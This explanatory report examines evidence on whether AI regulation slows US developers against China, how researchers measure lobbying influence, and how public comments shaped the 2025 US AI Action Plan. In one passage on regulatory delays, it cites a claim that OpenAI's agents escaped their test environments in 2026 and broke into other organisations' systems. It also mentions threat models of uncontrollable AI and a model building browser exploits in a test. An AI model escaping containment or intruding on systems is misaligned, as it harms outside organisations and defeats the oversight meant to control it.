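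Mueller also warned that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, enough to cut its profits by 40 percent. Most of that would go on setting up a quality management system from scratch, which Renda and colleagues estimate would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A firm would pay most of this only once, and many makers of regulated products such as medical devices already have such a system. But the example shows why a fixed cost that a large company would hardly notice can deter a small one.

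Both sides forecast the effects of a 2021 proposal. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, so neither estimate covers the rules that matter most to companies like OpenAI.

Better evidence that a technology law can reduce investment comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Economists could compare behaviour before and after that date, or between Europe and America. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that European technology ventures received fewer investments and less money than American ones after the law took effect. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

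Mert Demirer and colleagues studied the use of cloud computing, which is closer to AI development. They found that the law led European firms to store 26 percent less data and do 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms.

These studies are good evidence against the view that regulation is harmless to innovation, but their results may not carry over to AI:

- The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on far fewer products.
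- The investment study compares Europe with the United States. If investors moved money from one to the other, the difference between them would be larger than Europe's own loss.
- An app written by one person may disappear over a modest legal bill. A company that spends billions on training a model probably won't.

A country can lose products because of regulation without losing its competitive position. Both EU laws also apply to foreign companies that serve Europeans, so they burden American and Chinese rivals in the European market. European firms are at a disadvantage mainly if they depend more on that market or are less able to afford lawyers.

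Research on environmental law is more favourable to regulation. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies. Abiri cites the review in his case for well-designed rules. It helps balance the GDPR studies, but environmental rules are about as distant a comparison for AI regulation as privacy rules are.

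A lack of regulation can also cause delays. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A rule that prevented such incidents could save time, though nobody has shown that a particular rule would have prevented these.

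Regulation can therefore slow firms, and at least one broad European law seems to have done so. The evidence does not establish how far AI laws slow the leading developers, or whether foreign rivals benefit.

### Do rivals leave AI unregulated?

China has had binding rules on AI since before ChatGPT was released. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI that August. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

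The generative AI rules require providers of certain public services to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments, and their output must uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers preparing to meet these requirements need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

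The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces the rules partly by controlling access to the market. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. It also runs enforcement campaigns, and in the first phase of one in 2025 it acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

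A weaker version of the claim, that China regulates with its industry's success in mind, holds up better. An early draft of the generative AI rules would have required licences across the board and accurate output. As Abiri recounts, the final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it far less onerous. The final rules also apply only to services offered to the public, so a company can train and test a model internally without following them. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, argues that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri cautions that Beijing's internal debates are opaque, so scholars must infer its motives from speeches and changes to the text.

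China's rules also have different aims from many Western proposals. They mainly govern what a system says to the public, especially on politics, whereas SB 1047 concerned catastrophic harm from the most capable models. An American developer required to test for bioweapons risk would arguably bear a burden that its Chinese rival does not, but the Chinese rival has to censor its model and wait for approval, which an American company does not. The claim that China does not regulate AI is false, but whether its rules are lighter overall depends on which rules and companies one compares.

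### Do differing state laws impose large costs?

The best-known American estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is about privacy. In 2022 Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

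The figure applies to a future in which states across the country have passed their own laws, but only California, Virginia and Colorado had passed comprehensive ones when the report came out. It also depends on how much compliance work a company can reuse from one state to the next. Suppose complying with the first state's law costs $100,000. If each of the other 49 laws required the same work again, the total would be $5 million. If each added only 5 percent, it would be $345,000. The total would be much closer to $345,000 if the laws copied one another, and closer to $5 million if they defined the same terms differently.

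California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which deal only partly with AI, would cost businesses in the state about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules in 2025, its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. As with the EU AI Act, the cost depended mostly on how many businesses and systems the rules covered. Both estimates include ordinary companies that use software to make decisions about people, and most of these companies do not develop AI or compete with China. The estimates also cover only one state's rules, while the complaint about a patchwork concerns the extra cost of having different rules in many states.

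Companies are right that differing laws create duplicate work. But to measure the extra cost, an estimate would have to start with AI laws in force, identify where they conflict, and subtract what a single federal law would cost. Neither of these estimates does that, so they cannot show that the extra cost is large enough to affect America's standing against China.

### How much does regulation matter next to chips, money and power?

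The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much wider than the gap in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the US since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They blame American export controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, and consider it unlikely to catch up by 2030 because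 the controls restrict its main ways of expanding.

Anthropic's submission said that chip controls had constrained rivals, but it lacked this kind of evidence. The evidence only covers chips, however, and the short gap between American and Chinese models suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to do a lot with fewer chips. They may also have learned by copying the outputs of American models.

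China has the advantage in energy, and Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. At present Huawei has plenty of electricity but inferior chips, while American developers have better chips but too little electricity. The case for deregulation is more direct here, because permits for power lines and data centres are a form of regulation. A government could speed up those permits without changing its rules on AI models.

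Money and talent reinforce each other. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories earn far more revenue than Chinese ones and use it to hire researchers from around the world, including many from China. He adds that these researchers also come for the computing power. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

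None of these researchers measures how much each cause contributes to a country's position, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. Suppose regulation acted like a 17 percent charge on everything the American laboratory did, reducing its advantage in computing power from 3.5 times to 3. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures suggest, the American laboratory would still do research about 1.7 times as fast. If it lost its whole advantage in computing power, the two would work at the same speed.

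The calculation counts only the added cost of regulation, and a law that blocked a release or banned a kind of training data could do more damage. Still, it suggests that access to chips matters more than ordinary compliance work for the largest American developers. Europe is harder to judge because a simple comparison with America cannot separate the effects of its stricter rules from those of high energy prices and less venture capital. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness also stressed these problems.

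### Does removing safeguards make a country safer?

Even if a rule did slow American developers, dropping it might not improve national security. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He considers its effects over three periods.

In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which spread more easily if nobody has to disclose where content came from or pay for the harm it causes. In the medium term AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Governments can reduce that danger by evaluating models and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but deregulation would remove these protections. In the long term, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence could deploy systems that people cannot control. Each country removes safeguards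 because it fears the others will, but any lead soon disappears and all of them end up in more danger.

The argument explains well why a faster country is not automatically a safer one. But the rapid spread of AI, which Abiri uses to show that leads are short, also limits what one country's rules can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A law requiring American developers to test their models would do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. DNA screening, by contrast, can catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer used.

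Abiri's opponents reply that delay also carries strategic risks. Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If a rival were the first to obtain AI that greatly strengthened its armed forces, good safety laws at home might offer little protection.

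Parrack accepts that concern but still thinks the United States can slow its most advanced research without losing its advantage, as long as it keeps deploying AI. He argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, which would take years to match, rather than its research lead of a few months. With nine times the computing power, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase much of the US lead overnight. His conclusion depends heavily on chip controls continuing to work, and it would be weaker if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

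The strength of the reply depends on the safeguard. A country that paused training for a year could lose part of its lead, so it would have to weigh the benefits of the pause against that loss. Abolishing DNA screening would not improve any AI company's models, so a government that did so would accept the extra danger for almost no gain in speed.

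## How can the influence of a submission be measured?

Whether a competitiveness argument changed policy depends on what the government would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Checking the facts behind the argument does not settle the question, because a government can act on a weak claim or ignore a sound one. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in US rulemaking, distinguishes a group's success (getting the result it wanted) from its influence (causing that result).

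Researchers use four main methods. They compare a group's requests with the final policy, look for wording the two share, compare draft rules with final ones, or reconstruct how officials reached a decision.

### Comparing requests with the final policy

Preference attainment measures how closely a final policy matches what a group asked for. Suppose a trade group of AI developers makes ten requests in a government consultation, and seven of them appear in the final policy. Its preference attainment is 70 percent. But if five of the seven were already government policy before the consultation opened, the group's submission could have caused at most two changes.

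The group might reply that it stopped the government from abandoning the other five. That is possible, but the group would need evidence that the government was considering doing so.

The percentage also depends on how the researcher counts requests. If the group had split its permit request into three, for power lines, substations and buildings, and the government had granted all three, the score would have risen to nine out of 12, or 75 percent, with no change in the policy. A simple count also gives a new definition in an appendix the same weight as an exemption that saves companies millions.

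These problems matter less when researchers compare many groups over many decisions. *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) analyses the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other non-state actors on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Businesses were far less successful than citizen groups at getting the outcomes they wanted.

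This is good evidence against the view that business always gets its way in Brussels, but weaker evidence that citizen groups were more influential. Dür and colleagues explain that many of the Commission's proposals in those years aimed to protect consumers or the environment. Citizen groups therefore often wanted what the Commission had already proposed, while businesses were defending the existing rules. Citizen groups might do worse when the Commission itself wants to cut rules for the sake of competitiveness.

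### Looking for shared wording

If a policy contains an unusual sentence from a submission, its drafters probably read the submission or something that quoted it. Researchers call this overlap text reuse. It is most convincing as evidence of influence when the wording is rare and appears in no earlier document. A phrase such as "American leadership in AI" is almost no evidence, because companies and officials have both used it for years.

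A sentence copied from a submission shows where the wording came from, but not whether the submission changed the decision. An official who had already decided to speed up permits might borrow a company's sentence because it was well written. Officials can also accept a request and write it in their own words, so a lack of shared wording is not good evidence that they ignored a submission.

Software can look for similar meanings as well as identical words. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) compared lobby groups' position papers with speeches by members of the Parliament to find likely links. No list of true links existed, so the researchers checked their results against records of meetings and retweets between members and lobbyists. Their best method scored 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

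The method can help a researcher decide which relationships to investigate. But a member who retweets a lobby group may already agree with it, and similar texts do not show who persuaded whom.

### Comparing drafts with final rules

A published draft is a better starting point because it shows what the government intended before it received comments on the text. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* gives the example of a draft that omits environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls unequally on different communities. If activists raise the issue and the final policy addresses it, their pressure may have contributed to the change.

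According to Tran and colleagues, early studies of US rulemaking found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

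Large numbers of comments do not seem to have the same effect when they come from the public. Steven Balla and colleagues (2022) studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. In these campaigns, an organisation's supporters send identical or nearly identical letters. The agency cited these letters less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not make the changes that commenters requested, especially those requested by the campaigns.

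Judge-Lord objects that this design compares two parts of the same lobbying effort. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, might send a long legal comment and also organise thousands of short letters to show public support for it. Judge-Lord therefore measured whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and still found little evidence that public campaigns directly made them more successful. The effect of a campaign is hard to isolate, though, because groups may decide whether to run one based on how likely they think they are to win. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them.

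A submission's influence also depends on the kind of change it wins. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that US agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. When commenters only wanted clearer language, agencies made a change more than half the time. Agencies made changes significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy, and rarely changed policy in response to objections about a rule's legal basis. A company could therefore win many small corrections to a rule it had hoped to stop.

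Counting agencies' citations to comments would overstate the comments' influence. Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text, and an agency might have made some of the changes that came with the rest anyway.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations, such as deadlines, emissions limits and reporting duties, instead of whole rules. They gathered 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and used language models to match the comments with the obligations they discussed. They found 12,243 usable obligations in 29 of the rulemakings.

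The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Rules that attract many comments may change more for other reasons. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The agency revised 62 percent of those with at least one opponent and 68 percent of those with at least one supporter.

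Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, while the agency revised about 6,300. Even if the agency had revised all 684, almost nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations that no commenter in the sample had discussed. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, lawsuits, legal deadlines and the agency's own technical work could explain such changes.

This result may understate companies' influence. The sample came from a collection of EPA comments, more than half of which consist only of attachments, the format many organisations use. The researchers recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments. They also did not measure how many relevant comments their matching method missed.

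Fan and Yao also show why a comparison of drafts needs human readers. Their software classified a change as editorial if the old and new texts were very similar, but a small edit can change what a rule requires, such as extending a deadline from 30 days to 300. Of 116 revised obligations that had drawn the most comments, the software classified 58 as editorial. The two researchers then judged the same changes without seeing the software's results, asking whether the people regulated would have to behave differently, and classified only 15 as editorial.

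### Reconstructing the decision

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs a decision from dated documents and interviews. The researcher usually starts with the final policy and works backwards through drafts, emails and meeting records to find when an idea first appeared and who proposed it.

In the example of the trade group, suppose that an internal memo from a month before the consultation already recommends faster permits. Suppose also that the exemption for smaller developers first appears in a memo written a week after the group's submission. That memo uses the same $30 million threshold and cites the submission by name. Only one of the group's seven apparent successes then remains, but there is evidence that the group caused it.

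Process tracing gives the best chance of the four methods of learning why officials accepted a request, but it also depends most on the surviving records. Officials may settle a question by telephone and write the memo afterwards to justify the decision. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence in interviews, because clients pay them for it, and ministers have a reason to play it down. A researcher should therefore speak to both and give more weight to documents from the time than to recollections.

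The work takes so long that researchers can usually study only a few decisions. They may choose well-known disputes or ones with released documents, so their findings won't show how often submissions succeed in general.

### Did governments listen to comments on AI?

*Lost in Translation*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, claims in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns about AI. It compares one consultation from each of three countries. The US Commerce Department received 326 comments on open-weight models, Colombia received 73 on its plan for AI, and Australia received 510 on responsible AI.

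Aaronson and Moreno looked for public evidence that officials had used the responses. They then rated the governments on their own version of a scale published by IAP2, an international association of public participation specialists. The original scale has five levels, from informing people to letting them decide, and their version adds "Acknowledge" and "Responsive". All three governments reached "Acknowledge" but not "Responsive".

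The evidence behind these equal ratings is quite different:

- A US official said that the department had "listened to concerns", but did not say what they were. The authors found that its report did not show how comments had affected it.
- Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said it had included people's contributions, but the plan kept the structure and content of the draft and did not point out any changes.
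- Australia published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures. One was a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards for AI, which officials said reflected the feedback.

The Australian case is at least a partial exception to the paper's conclusion that none of the governments really changed policy in response to comments. Creating a temporary group is a small step, but the government attributed it to the consultation.

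The study mainly measured whether officials explained what they had done with the comments. It did not check how many of the respondents' requests the governments adopted. A government could accept a company's proposal without saying so, or publish a long response and change nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that governments explained themselves poorly, but weaker evidence that the comments had no effect. It also does not test whether companies were more successful than members of the public.

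### What these methods can miss

Companies and officials may already agree, for example that China is catching up, because they read the same news or worked in the same places. If a company asks for a policy that officials already favour, its preference attainment will be high even if nobody reads its submission. Dated speeches and earlier policy papers can reveal some of this agreement, but not what officials believed privately.

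Governments also influence the views they receive, because they write the questions and choose whom to invite and how people can respond. *Countering bias?* examined more than 350 major proposals by the European Commission from 2011 to 2016 and found that the range of groups consulted depended on the policy and the kind of consultation. Open online consultations were the most inclusive. Officials who want support for a decision could hold a small meeting with sympathetic companies and later cite their views. The policy would then match the companies' requests because officials had chosen whom to consult, not because the companies had influenced the decision.

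Other influence comes before a draft exists. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, studied more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 1995 and 2024. They used a language model to compare about 395,000 stated positions with the SEC's text. Firms agreed with the proposals 64 percent of the time, and retail investors, who are mostly private individuals, 39 percent.

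The letters cannot have caused this gap, because people wrote them after the SEC published its proposals. The researchers also compared each group with the average letter writer answering the same question. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Group | Agreement with the proposal | Agreement with the outcome when the SEC adopted a provision | Agreement with the outcome when the SEC dropped it |
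|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | +7.9 | +1.2 | −8.8 |
| Retail investors | −7.1 | Slightly negative | +7 |

Firms therefore had their largest advantage before the public could comment. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with a proposal. Early lobbying could explain this, but so could shared views, or a tendency among officials to meet firms that already agreed with them. Downing and colleagues say their study measures agreement, not the effect of the letters.

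Susan Webb Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied this earlier stage for 19 transport rules on which agencies had asked for comments before writing a proposal. She surveyed 133 of the people who commented. Of the 126 who answered a question about private contact with officials during that period, 49 said they had had some. About half of these thought the contact had a moderate to large effect on the rule.

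Yackee then compared what each respondent wanted with what the agency did next. In 91 of the 133 cases, the agency moved in the direction the respondent wanted, towards less regulation in 68 and more in 23. Private contact remained important when she accounted for other ways of influencing the agency. But her measure of influence relied partly on respondents' opinions, and respondents who got what they wanted may give a meeting too much credit. It also recorded only whether regulation increased or decreased, so an agency could move in the direction a respondent wanted without accepting any of their specific requests.

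Some lobbying succeeds by preventing a rule from being proposed. Six of the 19 rules Yackee studied were never proposed, and she found suggestive evidence that private contacts contributed to withdrawals. A study comparing proposed and final rules would leave out all six. It would also leave out any rule that officials never seriously considered because they expected companies to fight it. A company could have great influence this way without writing a submission or holding a meeting, and might leave no document for researchers to find.

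### Four tests for a particular case

General studies cannot show whether a particular submission changed a policy. A researcher can judge that by considering when the submission was made, how specific its request was, whether the government moved from its earlier position, and what else could explain the outcome.

A request can only have influenced a decision if it reached officials before they made the decision, which may have been months before they announced it. The memo about permits predates the trade group's submission, so the submission could not have been the source of that idea. The same group could still have raised it in an earlier conversation, so a researcher should also check records of meetings before the consultation.

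A match between a policy and a submission's request is less likely to be a coincidence if the request was specific. Almost any AI policy could satisfy a call to support innovation, but few people would independently choose an exemption threshold of exactly $30 million. The match would be much weaker evidence of influence if the government's own consultation paper had suggested that figure.

The third test is whether the government changed its mind. If its draft required every developer to carry out safety testing and the final policy exempted smaller ones, the submission may have influenced the change. If the government had promised the exemption before the consultation, the submission may have given it confidence or useful wording, but probably not the idea. A softer final policy also doesn't prove that officials changed their minds, because if they expect objections they can propose a stricter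 rule than they want and later appear to compromise.

Finally, a researcher has to consider what else could have caused the change. An association of startups might have asked for the same exemption a week earlier, or a new minister might have taken office. If several groups made the request, the researcher may be able to say that they influenced the decision together but not how much each contributed. The researcher also has to check whether the group's reasons influenced the decision. Suppose the group argued that safety tests would help foreign rivals, but the memo does not mention rivals and recommends the exemption because small firms cannot afford the tests. The submission may then have changed the policy even though its competitiveness argument persuaded nobody.

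## Did the submissions shape the US AI Action Plan?

President Trump set the goal of the AI Action Plan before his administration asked the public for comments, so the goal cannot have come from the submissions. They could still have influenced how the plan pursues it. The plan contains much of what companies asked for, but it leaves out their requests on copyright. The official who wrote most of the plan says that some comments were extremely useful, but that he had done most of his research before he joined the White House.

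### The goal came first

Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed an order that made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and he gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

The call for comments followed on February 6. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) called the plan a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance" and said the administration looked forward to incorporating the public's ideas. The government treated dominance as a settled goal and invited suggestions on how to pursue it.

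The administration also made its view of regulation public more than a month before comments closed. On February 11, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that onerous rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later quoted that speech to explain why Trump had revoked Biden's policies.

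The consultation closed on March 15. On April 24 the White House (2025) announced that it had published the comments. There were 10,068 after NITRD, the federal office that hosts the archive, removed duplicates and responses that did not address the request. The plan came out on July 23. The IAPP notes that it is advisory and has no legal force, but the three executive orders Trump issued alongside it do bind federal agencies. They cover ideological bias in AI the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

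Some of the plan's wording also appears in submissions, but the government used it first. The introduction promises a golden age of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", repeating the three aims of the January order word for word. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had quoted two of those aims in its letter to the White House, so a researcher who compared only the letter and the plan might wrongly think that officials had borrowed the phrase from the Chamber.

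### Whose concerns does the plan reflect?

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words that often appear together. If "grid", "power" and "permit" often occur in the same letters, the software might group them as one topic. They also analysed frequencies and examined groups such as academics, individuals and the private sector separately.

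Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

This is good evidence about which subjects the plan covers, but weaker evidence that companies persuaded anyone. Two organisations can write about the same topic and disagree, as Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation did about chip controls. The National Science Foundation notice had also suggested about 20 topics, including chips, data centres, energy, national security and export controls. Companies that followed the list would have covered many of the same subjects as the plan even if no official had read their letters.

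The list did not fully determine the plan's contents. It also included intellectual property and data privacy, but the plan contains no proposals on copyright or privacy law. Nearly all the individuals' comments were about copyright, so its omission may explain much of the difference between those comments and the plan.

The IAPP compared the plan with the comments of 755 organisations and identified specific matches and gaps:

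- **Common requests that the plan reflects:** education and training in AI, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government, industry and universities.
- **Common requests missing from the plan:** guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI.
- **Priorities that came mainly from the administration:** action against "woke AI", and pressure on states through federal funding. The plan also went further than the comments on chip manufacturing, export controls and military use.

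The AI Action Plan probably left out guardrails deliberately. Many organisations wanted risk-based rules, somewhat like those of the EU AI Act, and even some that shared the administration's priorities saw a need for limits. The AI Action Plan says that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage, which amounts to rejecting risk-based rules. The administration had taken this position before the consultation.

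How responsive the plan looks depends on which summary of the comments one uses. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reported that respondents generally wanted the plan to prioritise risk management and human rights. The American Action Forum, a think tank, began its list of five main themes with export controls and US leadership. The plan looks much more responsive when judged against the think tank's list.

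### Eight requests compared with the plan

The table compares eight requests with the plan's recommendations. The plan's text comes from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The last column shows whether each request was already government policy when the consultation opened on February 6.

| Request and main supporters | What the plan contains | Outcome | Already policy? |
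|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws (OpenAI, Google) | Limits on federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Partly adopted | No |
| Support open-weight models (Meta, Ai2, IFP) | A supportive environment, with release decisions left to developers | Adopted | No clear position |
| Tighten chip export controls (Anthropic) | Stronger enforcement and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment | Partly adopted | Controls existed, but not these additions |
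| Spread American AI abroad (OpenAI, Meta) | A programme to export complete packages of American AI | Adopted | The goal of dominance, but not the programme |
| Speed up energy and data centre permits (many organisations) | Faster environmental permits and use of federal land | Adopted | Yes, in general direction |
| Test models for national security risks (Anthropic) | Federal tests in partnership with developers | Adopted | A testing body existed, but its future was uncertain |
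| Settle copyright in AI training (OpenAI, Google and Meta for fair use; Hollywood for licences) | Nothing | Absent | No |
| Train and protect workers (universities, civil society, some companies) | Training and research on job losses, but no new limits on employers | Partly adopted | No; orders on training followed in April |

OpenAI got less of what it asked for on this list than one might expect, given that its views on regulation were close to the administration's. The plan did not override state laws as OpenAI had asked, and it did not address the company's request on copyright. Anthropic, which wanted a larger role for government, got the testing and faster permits it asked for and some of the chip controls. These results count against the idea that the plan simply gave the industry's advocates of deregulation what they wanted. They do not show that Anthropic was more influential, because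 a different list of requests would give different scores.

According to the IAPP, several companies and industry groups wanted Congress to pass a federal AI law instead of leaving regulation to the states. The Action Plan was advisory and could not override state law, but it recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. However, it added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation."

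Industry and the administration therefore wanted the same result, but the IAPP's comparison suggests that the administration came up with the funding condition itself. Trump went further in his speech announcing the plan, calling for a federal framework that would override state laws.

**Open models.** The AI Action Plan says that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", which is close to Meta's argument. It also gives reasons that do not involve a rival: startups can use open models without depending on a single supplier, and businesses may have sensitive data that they cannot send to the owner of a closed model. The plan does not include the export restrictions on model weights that Anthropic had recommended.

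The plan also supported the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and software. This was close to what Ai2, a research institute outside industry, had requested. But officials did not need the submissions to find this idea. Cantwell (2025), in *Q&A at Subcommittee Hearing*, told OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, that the Senate Commerce Committee had already passed bills on the research resource, AI education and technical standards.

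The plan addressed chip smuggling through features that show where a chip is and closer monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion. It did not include the lower limits on unlicensed orders that Anthropic had requested, or mention Nvidia's H20, which Anthropic wanted to keep out of China. Other organisations had also asked for stronger controls, so Anthropic can't take sole credit for the parts of the plan that match its requests.

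On exports, the AI Action Plan warned that if America failed to meet other countries' demand for AI, those countries would turn to its rivals. OpenAI had made a similar argument. The plan proposed that groups of companies offer foreign buyers a full set of American hardware, models and applications, with help from agencies such as the Export-Import Bank.

The plan matches the comments most closely on permits, but this is also where it most clearly reflects existing policy. The AI Action Plan says the administration has rejected "bureaucratic red tape" since Inauguration Day. Its proposals include exempting some data centre work from detailed environmental review. The IAPP considered that these proposals went further than those in the comments.

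America's AI Action Plan assigned the national security tests that Anthropic had requested to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute created under Biden. This support was harder to predict than faster permits, because the administration had denounced Biden's order on safe AI. The plan argued, much as Anthropic had, that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are likely to be a preview of what adversaries will soon have.

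This request is among the more likely of the eight to have influenced the plan, but Anthropic was not alone in making it. OpenAI and Google also supported voluntary federal testing, and many organisations praised the AI risk framework of NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. The plan also recommended research into how AI systems work and how to control them. Carvão and colleagues found that civil society groups argued for safety but that industry, apart from Anthropic, largely did not, so this recommendation is hard to describe as a victory for industry in general.

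The plan does not address copyright, so OpenAI and Meta did not get the government support for fair use that they wanted, and Hollywood did not get support for licensing. Trump did mention copyright in his speech, and the IAPP describes him as opposing copyright enforcement that inhibits innovation. The plan's omission probably suited AI companies better than copyright owners, because the companies could continue training their models unless a court stopped them, while owners who wanted payment needed a court or the government to act.

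On workforce policy, Carnegie Mellon University asked for AI education across subjects, and Amazon and Google emphasised retraining. Trump signed orders on AI education and skilled trades in April, after the comments closed, and the plan built on those orders. It proposed funding rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs because of AI, and a research centre in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on employment. It did not propose new limits on using AI to replace or monitor workers.

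Several smaller requests from companies also failed. The plan has no version of OpenAI's benchmark test for faster federal approval and does not mention Google's concerns about patents. It also includes a condition that few respondents had prioritised, which would allow the government to buy frontier language models only from developers who ensure the models are free from "top-down ideological bias".

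The Chamber of Commerce had proposed a list of existing laws on AI. The plan instead called for another public consultation, on federal rules that hinder AI. Kratsios (2026) told a House committee that OSTP had opened the consultation in late September 2025. Both involved reviewing existing rules, but the consultation's purpose was to find rules to change or remove.

### How the plan's author used the comments

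The administration has not published an account of which comments it accepted. When it released the comments, Kratsios said their number reflected "the deep interest Americans have" in AI, but he did not say what officials had learned from them. The plan's introduction and recommendations do not mention the comments.

The best account comes from Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP who wrote most of the plan. Ball joined the office in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, about a month after the consultation closed. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he said that many comments were very helpful and some were "extremely useful". His main example was specific, practical advice on power for data centres, which helped him get up to speed. He also read perspectives he would never have considered, such as those of groups representing dairy farmers.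 He wanted to include a section on agriculture but did not find enough proposals he was confident in.

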